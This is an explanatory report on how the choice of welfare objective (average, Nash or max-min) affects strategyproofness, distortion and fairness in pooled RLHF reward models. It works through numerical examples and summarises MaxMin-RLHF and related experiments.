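# How the choice of welfare objective changes the price of strategyproofness in pooled reward models

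## What is a pooled reward model, and what does truthful aggregation cost?

A pooled reward model is a statistical model that scores an AI system's possible answers using the combined judgements of many people. Developers use such models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Because everyone's judgements go into one reward model, people who disagree about what makes a good answer still get the same system.

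That makes RLHF a method of collective decision, which economists have long studied as social choice theory. People may misstate their preferences to get a result they like better, a standing problem in that field. Some rules for combining preferences remove any reason to do this, typically by ignoring part of what people report, such as how strongly they feel. Ignoring that information sometimes leads to a worse outcome than using it would. How much worse depends on how we judge outcomes for a group. Three common standards are the average person's reward, the reward of the person who fares worst, and the geometric mean of everybody's rewards.

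### From comparisons to one policy

Call anyone whose comparisons train the reward model a labeler, and let there be k of them. A labeler can also be a group whose members share the same preferences; Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use the word "party" for both cases. The labeler sees a prompt and two candidate answers, A and B, and picks one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the labeler attaches a number, the reward r, to each answer, and that she picks A with probability

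exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, she picks each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. The formula is useful because it also works in reverse. Given a set of recorded picks, one can search for the reward function that makes those picks most probable, and that function is the reward model. Theoretical papers mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the answer, so the search is for the weights.

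The second stage concerns the policy, meaning a rule that gives, for every prompt, a probability to each possible answer. A language model with its parameters fixed is a policy. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters so that the expected score from the reward model goes up. (Some methods fold the two stages into one and train the policy on the comparisons directly.)

A developer can pool preferences before or after fitting reward functions. The first method fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, without recording who made them. The second fits a reward function for each labeler and then combines the k functions. Zhong and colleagues give an example of what the first method loses. Half the population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair is tied in the pooled comparisons, so the reward model can't identify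 B as the compromise and may favor A or C by chance, which gives half the people a reward of 0. Fitting a reward function for each labeler lets the developer see that B gives everyone 1/2.

Either way, the result is a single policy that all labelers share. A developer could avoid the conflict by training a separate model for each person or for each cluster of similar people, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do that. The paper also covers the case of a single model, which a regulator, for instance, might require.

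To say how well a labeler fares, write J_i(π) for the reward of labeler i under the policy π:

J_i(π) = the expected value of r_i(s, a),

where the prompt s comes from the prompts that the system will meet in use and the answer a comes from π. The word "expected" matters here. Suppose a developer flips a weighted coin, uses policy π with probability p, and otherwise uses policy π′. Labeler i then gets

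p × J_i(π) + (1 − p) × J_i(π′).

Mixing two policies mixes their expected rewards in the same proportions. In the example of Zhong and colleagues, an even mix of A and C gives everybody an expected reward of 1/2, so people who care only about expected reward find it as good as B. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, a single set of model parameters can give every labeler the same expected reward as the mix, either exactly or as closely as one likes. No separate lottery between policies is needed, because the model already picks its answers at random.

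### Three welfare objectives

A policy thus yields a list of k rewards, and a welfare objective turns the list into one number:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average, (J_1 + … + J_k) / k.
- Max-min welfare, also called egalitarian, is the smallest reward on the list, min(J_1, …, J_k).
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean, (J_1 × … × J_k)^(1/k).

Zhong and colleagues treat the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as members of one family of welfare objectives. Each objective raises the rewards to a power α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/α. This gives the plain average at α = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α goes to negative infinity. Lower values of α give more weight to poorly served labelers.

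If no reward is negative, the minimum reward under any one policy never exceeds the geometric mean, which never exceeds the average. For example, if two labelers get 1/4 and 1, the minimum is 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. The first inequality holds because every reward is at least as large as the smallest, so the product of the k rewards is at least the smallest reward to the kth power. The second is the classical inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. All three numbers are equal when every labeler gets the same reward.

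Mixing never helps the average, since the average of a mix lies between the averages of its parts, but it can help the other two. For example, the worst-off half of the population gets 0 under A alone or C alone, and 1/2 under the even mix. The formulas also assume a zero point and a scale for each labeler's rewards, and comparisons alone can't determine either.

The ordering compares three measurements of a single policy, so it doesn't show which objective loses the most when labelers must have an incentive to be honest.

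### What truthfulness demands

A rule here is any procedure that takes the labelers' reports and returns a shared policy. The rule is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Labeler i's gain is measured by J_i, the policy's value under her true reward function. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a false report as a set of picks made according to some reward function other than the labeler's own. Under this definition, a labeler is still truthful if she sometimes picks her less preferred answer by chance, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

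A small example from the same paper shows why averaging is not strategyproof. Two labelers report rewards for two answers, a and b, and the rule chooses the answer with the higher average.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are truthful | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average with the false report | 1/4 | 3/8 |

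If both labelers tell the truth, the rule chooses a, and labeler 1 gets 1/2. She prefers b by 1/4. If she triples that gap by reporting a reward of 0 for a, the rule switches to b and she gets 3/4. Labeler 2's reward falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Requiring reported rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would not prevent this, because both of her reports already do.

The damage can be far greater than in this case. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example where one labeler claims to care greatly about a feature that nobody cares about. The feature goes together with an answer she slightly likes, and her claim lowers the average reward from near its maximum to almost zero.

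Real labelers can still exaggerate even though they pick between answers instead of writing down rewards. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler whose favourite is ahead by 1/2 in reward should pick it about 62 percent of the time. If she picks it every time, her slight preference will look like a strong one. Pooling the comparisons without recording who made them limits this exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on such a pool gives labelers the same expected rewards as a procedure that, for each question, draws a labeler at random and copies her pick, so long as the questions in training resemble those in use. A labeler who always picks her favourite already has the most influence the procedure allows, and if everybody picks that way, the procedure is strategyproof. Rules that fit a separate reward function to each labeler and then average them have no such limit.

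The same paper describes what all strategyproof rules have in common. For any one labeler, such a rule works like a menu. The other labelers' reports alone determine which policies are on the menu, and the rule gives her the one she likes best according to her own report. A lie therefore cannot get her a policy she likes better than the one she would get by reporting honestly. Averaging is not strategyproof because labeler 1 in the table preferred b but could get it only by lying.

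Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that some labelers might misreport their preferences to push a language model towards narratives that suit their views. Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where users give extreme scores to pull the overall rating their way. These arguments rest more on incentives than on documented manipulation in RLHF. Much of the technical work assumes honest feedback, and Zhong and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The incentive to misreport deserves more concern when labelers have more at stake. A contractor paid by the hour may not care what the finished model is like, but an interest group among the labelers presumably does.

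Payments could in principle remove the incentive to misreport. Park and colleagues design a charge that makes each labeler pay for the harm her report does to the others, so that she does best by telling the truth and the pooled result maximises the group's total welfare. They imagine a government agency levying the charge as a tax, or a company building it into labelers' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such financial incentives as often impractical, and the results on the price of strategyproofness discussed here leave payments out. *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) observes that money also provides a common scale for comparing different people's utilities, so without it the scale has to come from somewhere else.

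### The price of strategyproofness

Without payments, what does honesty cost? Fix a welfare objective W and some assumption about which rewards the labelers might have. For a given strategyproof rule and a given set of true rewards, divide the highest W that any policy could reach by the W that the rule does reach. Find the set of rewards for which this ratio is largest; that is the rule's worst case. The price of strategyproofness for W is the worst-case ratio of the best strategyproof rule, the one whose worst case is least bad:

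price = min over strategyproof rules of max over reward profiles of (best achievable W / W under the rule).

A price of 1 means that a strategyproof rule can achieve the maximum welfare for every set of rewards. A price of 2 means that even the best strategyproof rule achieves only half the available welfare for some set of rewards. The price is infinite if every strategyproof rule yields zero welfare for some set of rewards where more was possible. The definition treats reports as exact reward functions, so the price doesn't include welfare lost by estimating rewards from too few comparisons.

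The two labelers in the table can illustrate the ratio. The random-labeler rule, which mixes the labelers' favourite policies with equal weight, is strategyproof. Each labeler's report decides only which policy gets her share of the mix, so she has no reason to name anything but her favourite. Here the rule mixes a and b evenly, so labeler 1 gets 5/8 and labeler 2 gets 1/4.

| Objective | Best achievable | Random-labeler rule | Ratio |
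|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

These ratios are for one rule and one set of rewards, while the price of strategyproofness is defined by the best strategyproof rule and the worst set of rewards. All three objectives choose policy a here, which gives both labelers 1/2, but the loss under the same strategyproof rule depends on the objective. Max-min welfare falls by half and average welfare by an eighth.

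Objectives can also have the same price of strategyproofness when they favor different policies. Suppose one answer gives two labelers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.4. The average is highest if the policy always gives the first answer, and the minimum is highest if it always gives the second. The geometric mean is highest if the policy gives the first answer one time in six, which yields expected rewards of 1/2 and 1/3. But if the developer knew these rewards beforehand, it could install the best policy for any of the three objectives without collecting reports, so the price would be 1 for all three.

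The price of strategyproofness measures how much each objective loses against its own optimum when reports must be truthful, not how far apart the policies chosen under different objectives are. A low price for max-min welfare does not mean that a max-min policy gives high average welfare, and a developer who switches objectives to get a lower price also changes the goal.

It is also a worst-case figure, and ordinary disagreements may be much milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random-labeler rule on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In each case, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best average welfare. They also prove that no finite bound on the loss holds in general in their setting, which measures rewards relative to a random choice. The worst losses occur when a small group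 with a very strong preference opposes a large majority with a weak one, a pattern their data did not show.

Papers define the loss differently, so comparing their figures can be misleading. Wojtowicz and colleagues put the optimum in the numerator, as this report does. Kleine Buening and colleagues invert the fraction and show that a strategyproof method may secure at most 1/k of the best average welfare, which is a price of at least k in this report's convention. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, studies how to divide goods between two people and calls a rule "0.67776-competitive", which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.48. Bei, Li and Luo (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, use the phrase "price of strategyproofness" for a ratio of at least 1, but they compare with the best allocation that meets two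 fairness conditions, which can be well below the best allocation overall. Some papers state Nash welfare as a plain product instead of a geometric mean. With four labelers, a fall in the product to a sixteenth of its value corresponds to a fall in the geometric mean to half.

The convention that needs the most care is measuring welfare by distance. When each labeler has an ideal outcome, it is natural to minimize how far the chosen outcome lies from those ideals. Park and colleagues do this when they define a labeler's welfare as minus the distance between her opinion and the pooled one. The ratio is then the rule's distance divided by the smallest possible distance, and it can be very different from the ratio for rewards. Suppose a labeler's reward is 1 minus her distance from the outcome, the best policy leaves an average distance of 0.1, and a strategyproof rule leaves 0.2. The ratio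 is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for distances and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for rewards.

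## Which objective does an ordinary pooled reward model pursue, and what must be known to pursue another?

The price of strategyproofness depends on how we measure rewards, and for max-min and Nash welfare the best policy does too. For example, say answer a gives three labelers rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and answer b gives them 0, 0 and 1. If a policy chooses a with probability p and b otherwise, labelers 1 and 2 each get an expected reward of p, and labeler 3 gets 1 − p.

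The average reward is (1 + p)/3, which grows with p, so the utilitarian policy always gives a. The minimum reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at p = 1/2. The geometric mean is the cube root of p²(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3, so the Nash policy gives a two thirds of the time.

| Policy | Probability of a | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
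| Nash | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Max-min | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Shifting or stretching one labeler's rewards

Adding 1 to both of labeler 3's rewards makes a worth 1 to her and b worth 2, so she still prefers b by 1. Her expected reward becomes 2 − p, which is never below 1, while labelers 1 and 2 get p, which is never above 1. These two are therefore the worst off under every policy, so the max-min policy always gives a. The Nash policy also always gives a, because p²(2 − p) increases up to p = 1. The utilitarian policy does not change.

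Suppose instead that we double labeler 3's original rewards, to 0 and 2, so her expected reward is 2 − 2p. The average is now 2/3 for every p, so a utilitarian is indifferent between all policies. Max-min welfare is highest where p = 2 − 2p, at p = 2/3. The Nash policy stays the same, because doubling one factor doubles the product for every policy.

| Labeler 3's rewards for a and b | Utilitarian p | Max-min p | Nash p |
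|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | any | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The same reasoning works for any number k of labelers and any number of answers. Adding a constant c to one labeler's rewards adds c/k to the average under every policy, so it never changes which policy has the highest average. Multiplying one labeler's rewards by a positive number s multiplies every policy's geometric mean by s^(1/k), so it never changes the Nash policy.

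Each objective therefore requires different information about people's rewards. To maximise the average, a developer has to know whether labeler 3 gains more from b than labelers 1 and 2 lose together. The developer needs a common unit of reward for this, but doesn't need to know who is already better off. To maximise the minimum, the developer has to know who is worst off, which requires both a common unit and zero points that are comparable across people. Nash welfare needs only a zero point for each labeler, not a common unit. However, it is more sensitive than max-min welfare to shifting everyone's zero point by the same amount. If we add 1 to all three labelers' rewards in the original example, the max-min policy still chooses a with probability 1/2, but the Nash policy now always chooses a.

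### What comparisons reveal

Adding a constant to both rewards does not change the gap between them, so it does not change any Bradley-Terry probability. Labeler 3 picks b equally often whether her rewards are 0 and 1 or 1 and 2. No number of comparisons can distinguish these cases, although the max-min and Nash policies differ between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the unknown constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. A utilitarian can ignore the constants because, averaged over prompts, they add the same amount to J_i under every policy.

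Comparisons do carry some information about scale. If labeler 3's rewards are 0 and 2, she picks b more consistently than if they are 0 and 1. But to read the extra consistency as a stronger preference, we have to assume that the same gap makes everybody equally consistent. A more general version of the formula multiplies the reward gap by a precision β:

probability of picking A over B = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

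We can infer only the product of β and the gap from the picks, so a careful labeler with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference can produce identical records. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that all users have the same β but let their utilities differ freely. Adding up rewards across people requires some assumption of this kind. Even then, it doesn't help if labelers never err, because a person who always picks her favourite gives no sign of how much she prefers it.

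### Choosing a zero point

The zero point has to come from something other than the comparisons, such as a reference policy (for example, the model before fine-tuning) or each labeler's worst outcome. These two choices can lead to different policies.

We can add a useless answer c to the example, worth 0 to labelers 1 and 2 and −1 to labeler 3. If the model always gave c before fine-tuning and we count rewards from there, a is worth 1 to labeler 3 and b is worth 2. This is the shifted case from before, so the max-min and Nash policies both always give a. If we instead count from each labeler's worst outcome, the result depends on whether c is on the list of possible answers. Without c, labeler 3's worst outcome is a, and max-min mixes a and b evenly. With c, her worst outcome is c, and max-min always gives a, so adding an answer that no sensible policy would give changes the max-min policy.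 A language model can produce endless bad answers, so a zero point at the worst outcome means little until someone specifies which answers are possible.

Reference policies can also cause problems. If the reference is an even mix of a and b, any gain for labelers 1 and 2 is a loss for labeler 3. The best achievable minimum gain is then 0, so the ratio that defines the price is undefined.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure rewards relative to a random choice between the two answers on offer, which scores zero. They use that zero as one possible floor, maximising average welfare on the condition that nobody does worse than under random answers. In their language-model data, the utilitarian policy, ordinary pooled training and the random-labeler rule each left some annotators below this floor. Imposing the floor removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as they tightened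 the floor. A small number of annotators accounted for the loss. If the developer raises the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is the max-min policy with the highest average welfare.

The zero point also affects the price for utilitarian welfare, even though it doesn't affect the utilitarian policy, because the price is a ratio and adding a constant to its numerator and denominator changes it. In the example, the random-labeler rule gives outcome a two thirds of the time. With the original rewards, it reaches an average of 0.56 against a best of 0.67, a ratio of 1.2. After we add 1 to labeler 3's rewards, it reaches 0.89 against a best of 1, a ratio of 1.125. For Nash welfare, the same change raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.19. The effect can be much larger, since the unlimited loss that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for the random-labeler rule depends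 on setting the zero at a random choice. With the zero at each labeler's worst outcome, the rule always achieves at least 1/k of the best average.

### What plain pooling maximises

So far the developer has had a reward function for each labeler, but ordinary RLHF fits a single one to everyone's choices. One might hope that this shared function approximates the average of people's rewards. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to learn that average, on the ground that widely accepted axioms support it.

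In general, the pooled fit misses this target. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison against the answers it could face. The term comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks below it. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

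Leaving aside a small penalty term in the proof, the best fit predicts each answer's actual number of wins exactly. If it predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

If labeler 3's original rewards are tripled, b is worth 3 to her. The average reward is then 1 for b and 2/3 for a, so a utilitarian would always give b. With a precision of 1, labelers 1 and 2 each pick a 73.1 percent of the time, and labeler 3 picks a 4.7 percent of the time. If all three supply equally many comparisons, a wins 50.3 percent of them, and the pooled reward model ranks a above b. Tripling labeler 3's rewards raised her rate of picking b only from 73 to 95 percent. Because that rate can't exceed 100 percent, very strong preferences count for less than their full weight.

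Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather see other information than details about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gain a little, but the low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

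Better statistics can't fix this in general. The same paper proves that if labelers always pick their favourite and the data don't record who made each pick, every deterministic method of learning a reward function will, for some population, order some answers differently from the average, even with unlimited comparisons. The order can match the average under milder conditions, for example if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the average is always the better guide, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

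### How much average welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that the method learns. The formula resembles the price of strategyproofness, but labelers in this model are honest, and the loss arises because comparisons don't reveal how much people care. The paper lets each user's utilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and gives all users the same precision β. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

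If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof uses a population in which every pair of answers is tied. At β = 5, let about 2.5 percent of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group picks a almost every time, and the large group picks against it 51.2 percent of the time. These effects cancel, so a wins half its comparisons with any other answer. The data contain no sign that a is special, yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

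The bound is close to 1 when β is small because the probability of a pick then changes nearly in proportion to the reward gap, so averaging the probabilities across labelers nearly recovers the average gap. With enough labelers, noisy choices therefore reveal more about the average than decisive ones do.

Without any restriction on the policy, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at most the square of this bound. For large β it is at least about β, which is twice the optimum. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the optimum exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, and the method has nothing to do with Nash welfare.)

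In practice, developers keep the policy close to the model they started from. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which this restriction makes the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with β. In these cases, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer c that the starting model hardly ever gives. The fitted rewards describe c well but rank the answers a and b in the wrong order, and the restricted policy can only choose between a and b. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) attributes the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. When the two distributions match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

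These losses would disappear if the developer knew more about each labeler. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated comparisons from one labeler would reveal her utilities up to an added constant, which is enough to maximise average utility. Maximising max-min or Nash welfare would also require a zero point for each labeler.

### Following a randomly drawn labeler

The equivalence that Wojtowicz and colleagues proved between pooled training and copying a randomly drawn labeler concerns questions with two possible answers and rewards that are weighted sums of features. For a question z, let α_z be the difference between the two answers' features, and let μ_z be the share of training picks that go to the first answer. Let θ be the weights that pooled training fits. If questions have the same distribution in training and in use, then

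E[(σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2) α_z] = E[(μ_z − 1/2) α_z],

where E averages over questions. The left side, which the paper calls the model's impact, determines everyone's welfare: a labeler whose own weights are θ_i gets θ_i times the impact. The right side is the impact of copying a randomly drawn labeler, because μ_z is the probability that her pick goes to the first answer.

At the best fit of a logistic model, the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies have the same feature-weighted average. Subtracting 1/2 from each side gives the equation. The predictions can still be wrong on particular questions, since only the averages have to agree.

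With the original rewards and a precision of 1, labelers 1 and 2 pick a 73.1 percent of the time and labeler 3 picks it 26.9 percent of the time. The pooled share is 57.7 percent, and the trained model gives a that often. By the Borda result, though, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives a. The results differ because they assume different second stages of training. RLHF normally penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the best policy under that penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The reward is first divided by λ, the weight of the penalty, so a smaller λ lets the policy move further. The fitted reward gap here is 0.31. If the starting model gives a and b equally often, the trained policy gives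 a 57.7 percent of the time at λ = 1 and about 96 percent of the time at λ = 0.1, and the share approaches 100 percent as λ approaches 0.

If labelers never err, μ_z is the share of labelers who prefer the first answer, weighted by how many comparisons each supplies. Pooled training then acts as a vote on each question, and the model gives each answer as often as labelers vote for it. This is strategyproof because a labeler who votes for her favourite moves the share the way she wants on every question. If each labeler's fraction of the comparisons is also the same on every question, the result is the random-labeler rule weighted by those fractions.

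Real labelers do err, so they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. With finite precision, the model's impact is a weighted average of the impacts of the labelers' reported preferences, and each report's impact depends on how strong the preference appears. A labeler gains by multiplying all her weights by a number greater than 1, and a larger number always gains her more. In the example, labeler 3 gets b 42.3 percent of the time if she is honest, 47.3 percent if she answers as though she cared twice as much, and 51.3 percent if she picks b in every comparison.

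Noise in labelers' picks lets comparisons reveal how strongly people feel, but it also gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. This incentive shrinks as labelers become more decisive. The distance between the trained model's impact and that of the random-labeler rule is at most a constant times the weighted average of e^(−ηm) over labelers, where η is the precision of their picks and m is a labeler's smallest reward gap on any question. If a labeler is nearly indifferent on even one question, her m is small and the guarantee is weak for her.

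Exaggeration helps labeler 3 much more when the policy maximises the fitted reward. When labeler 3 always picks b, the pooled share for a falls from 57.7 to 48.7 percent, so the reward model ranks b higher and the policy switches from always giving a to always giving b. Labeler 3's reward rises from 0 to 1, the rewards of labelers 1 and 2 each fall from 1 to 0, and the average falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

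Even without noise, such a policy isn't strategyproof when there are three or more answers, because the Borda count can be manipulated. Suppose one labeler ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above a above c, and both always choose according to their rankings. Answers a and b tie, and the policy chooses between them at random. If the first labeler falsely picks c over b whenever she sees that pair, b loses half of its comparisons with c, and a wins.

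## How is a max-min policy trained, and how can a labeler exploit it?

Ordinary pooled training doesn't optimize max-min welfare, so a developer who wants a max-min policy has to change both stages of RLHF. The reward stage has to produce a separate reward function for each labeler or group, so that the developer can identify who is worst off. The policy stage has to raise the lowest expected reward instead of a single pooled score. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for both, and researchers often compare newer methods against it.

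### Finding the groups

The procedure assumes that labelers fall into groups whose members share the same preferences. The data show who made each comparison but not which group she belongs to, so the developer has to work out the groups and their reward functions together. The procedure does this with a form of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is missing. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one rough reward model for each, and alternates two steps:

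1. For each labeler, calculate how probable her recorded picks are under each reward model, and put her in the group whose model makes them most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the labelers now in its group.

Suppose a labeler made three picks. Reward model X gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, for a joint probability of 0.22. Reward model Y gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a joint probability of 0.27, so she joins the group for Y. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. The developer sets the number of groups in advance. If that number is too low, people who disagree have to share a reward function, and the problems of pooling return inside the group.

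### Training for whoever is worst off

The policy stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. Before each step, the developer estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. The PPO step then moves the policy towards that group's reward function, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

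min over groups u of J_u(π) − λ × KL(π, starting model),

where λ is the weight of the penalty and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's answer probabilities differ from those of the starting model.

In the earlier example, answer a gives three labelers rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and answer b gives them 0, 0 and 1. If the policy starts by always giving a, labeler 3 is worst off, so the updates move it towards b. Once b has more than half the probability, labelers 1 and 2 are worst off, and the updates move it back. Ignoring the penalty, the policy settles near the even mix, which is the max-min policy. Adding a hundred labelers with the same preferences as labelers 1 and 2 would not change this, because the objective doesn't depend on group size.

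Max-min training identifies the worst-off group by comparing the groups' fitted rewards. This comparison requires a common unit and comparable zero points, which labelers' picks alone can't provide.

### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem about what a single reward model can't do. With enough data, a pooled model learns an average of the groups' pick probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. Let η be the share of group u, and let ε measure how distinctive its picks are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their pick probabilities, which is 0 when they always agree in their probabilities and grows as they diverge. The paper shows that the pooled reward parameters differ from the group's own by at least

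ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where D is the largest possible length of an answer's feature vector. A distinctive group with a small share of the data therefore gets a reward model that fits it badly.

The theorem uses this to derive a lower bound on the group's "alignment gap", which is the value the group would get from a policy trained for it alone minus the value it gets from the pooled policy, with the penalty included in both. The published bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), but the last step of the proof squares the distance between the parameters without squaring the lower bound on that distance. Squaring both gives a bound proportional to ε²(1 − η)², which is weaker because neither ε nor 1 − η exceeds 1.

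The theorem measures each group's alignment gap against what the group would get from a policy of its own. No shared policy can give two groups with different favourites all of that, so a max-min policy has alignment gaps too, but it divides the loss differently. In the example above, a policy that always gives a leaves labeler 3 with a gap of 1 and the others with none, while the max-min policy leaves everyone with a gap of 1/2.

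### The first experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the procedure on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write movie reviews. They built a majority group that wanted positive reviews and supplied 80 percent of the preference data, and a minority group that wanted short reviews and supplied the other 20 percent. A policy trained on one pooled reward model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences don't conflict much, so the test shows that the procedure can account for a neglected group but gives little evidence about harder disagreements.

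A larger test used the 2023 model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the labelers. In one pair of groups, the first wanted answers an elementary school student could follow, and the second wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. Another pair set concise answers against thorough ones, and a third set friendly answers against unfriendly ones. Each training set had 60 labelers, and the grouping step sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

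The single reward model did badly for minorities. On the pair with school and PhD readers, it predicted the minority's picks 70 percent of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained policies and, on 50 test prompts, asked GPT-4 whether each group would prefer the policies' answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates in percent, with the group that became the majority in the uneven data listed first.

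| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School / PhD | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The max-min policy beats the 10-to-1 model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group. But the paper describes the max-min training data as evenly split, so the model trained on equal groups is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the gain is 8 points for the PhD readers and less than 3 points in the other five cases, which is too small to be reliable with 50 prompts.

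### When the worst-off group is small

Group size doesn't enter the max-min objective, but it affects how accurately each group's reward model is fitted. A group that supplies 1 percent of the comparisons gets a reward model fitted to only those comparisons, and the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this weakens the method when the worst-off group is also a small minority, which is when the method matters most.

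Their remedy is to learn a small set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and model each group's reward function as a weighted mix of those traits. A small group's own data then only has to determine its weights. To implement this, the developer adds one shared layer to the reward model and a separate output for each group.

The researchers compared this with MaxMin-RLHF on three tasks. The first was movie reviews again, but now the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. The second was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority about step-by-step explanation, and both gave some weight to a correct answer. The third was single-turn dialogue. The table gives the minority's average score on the first two tasks, and its last row is for a max-min policy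 trained on the true reward functions.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

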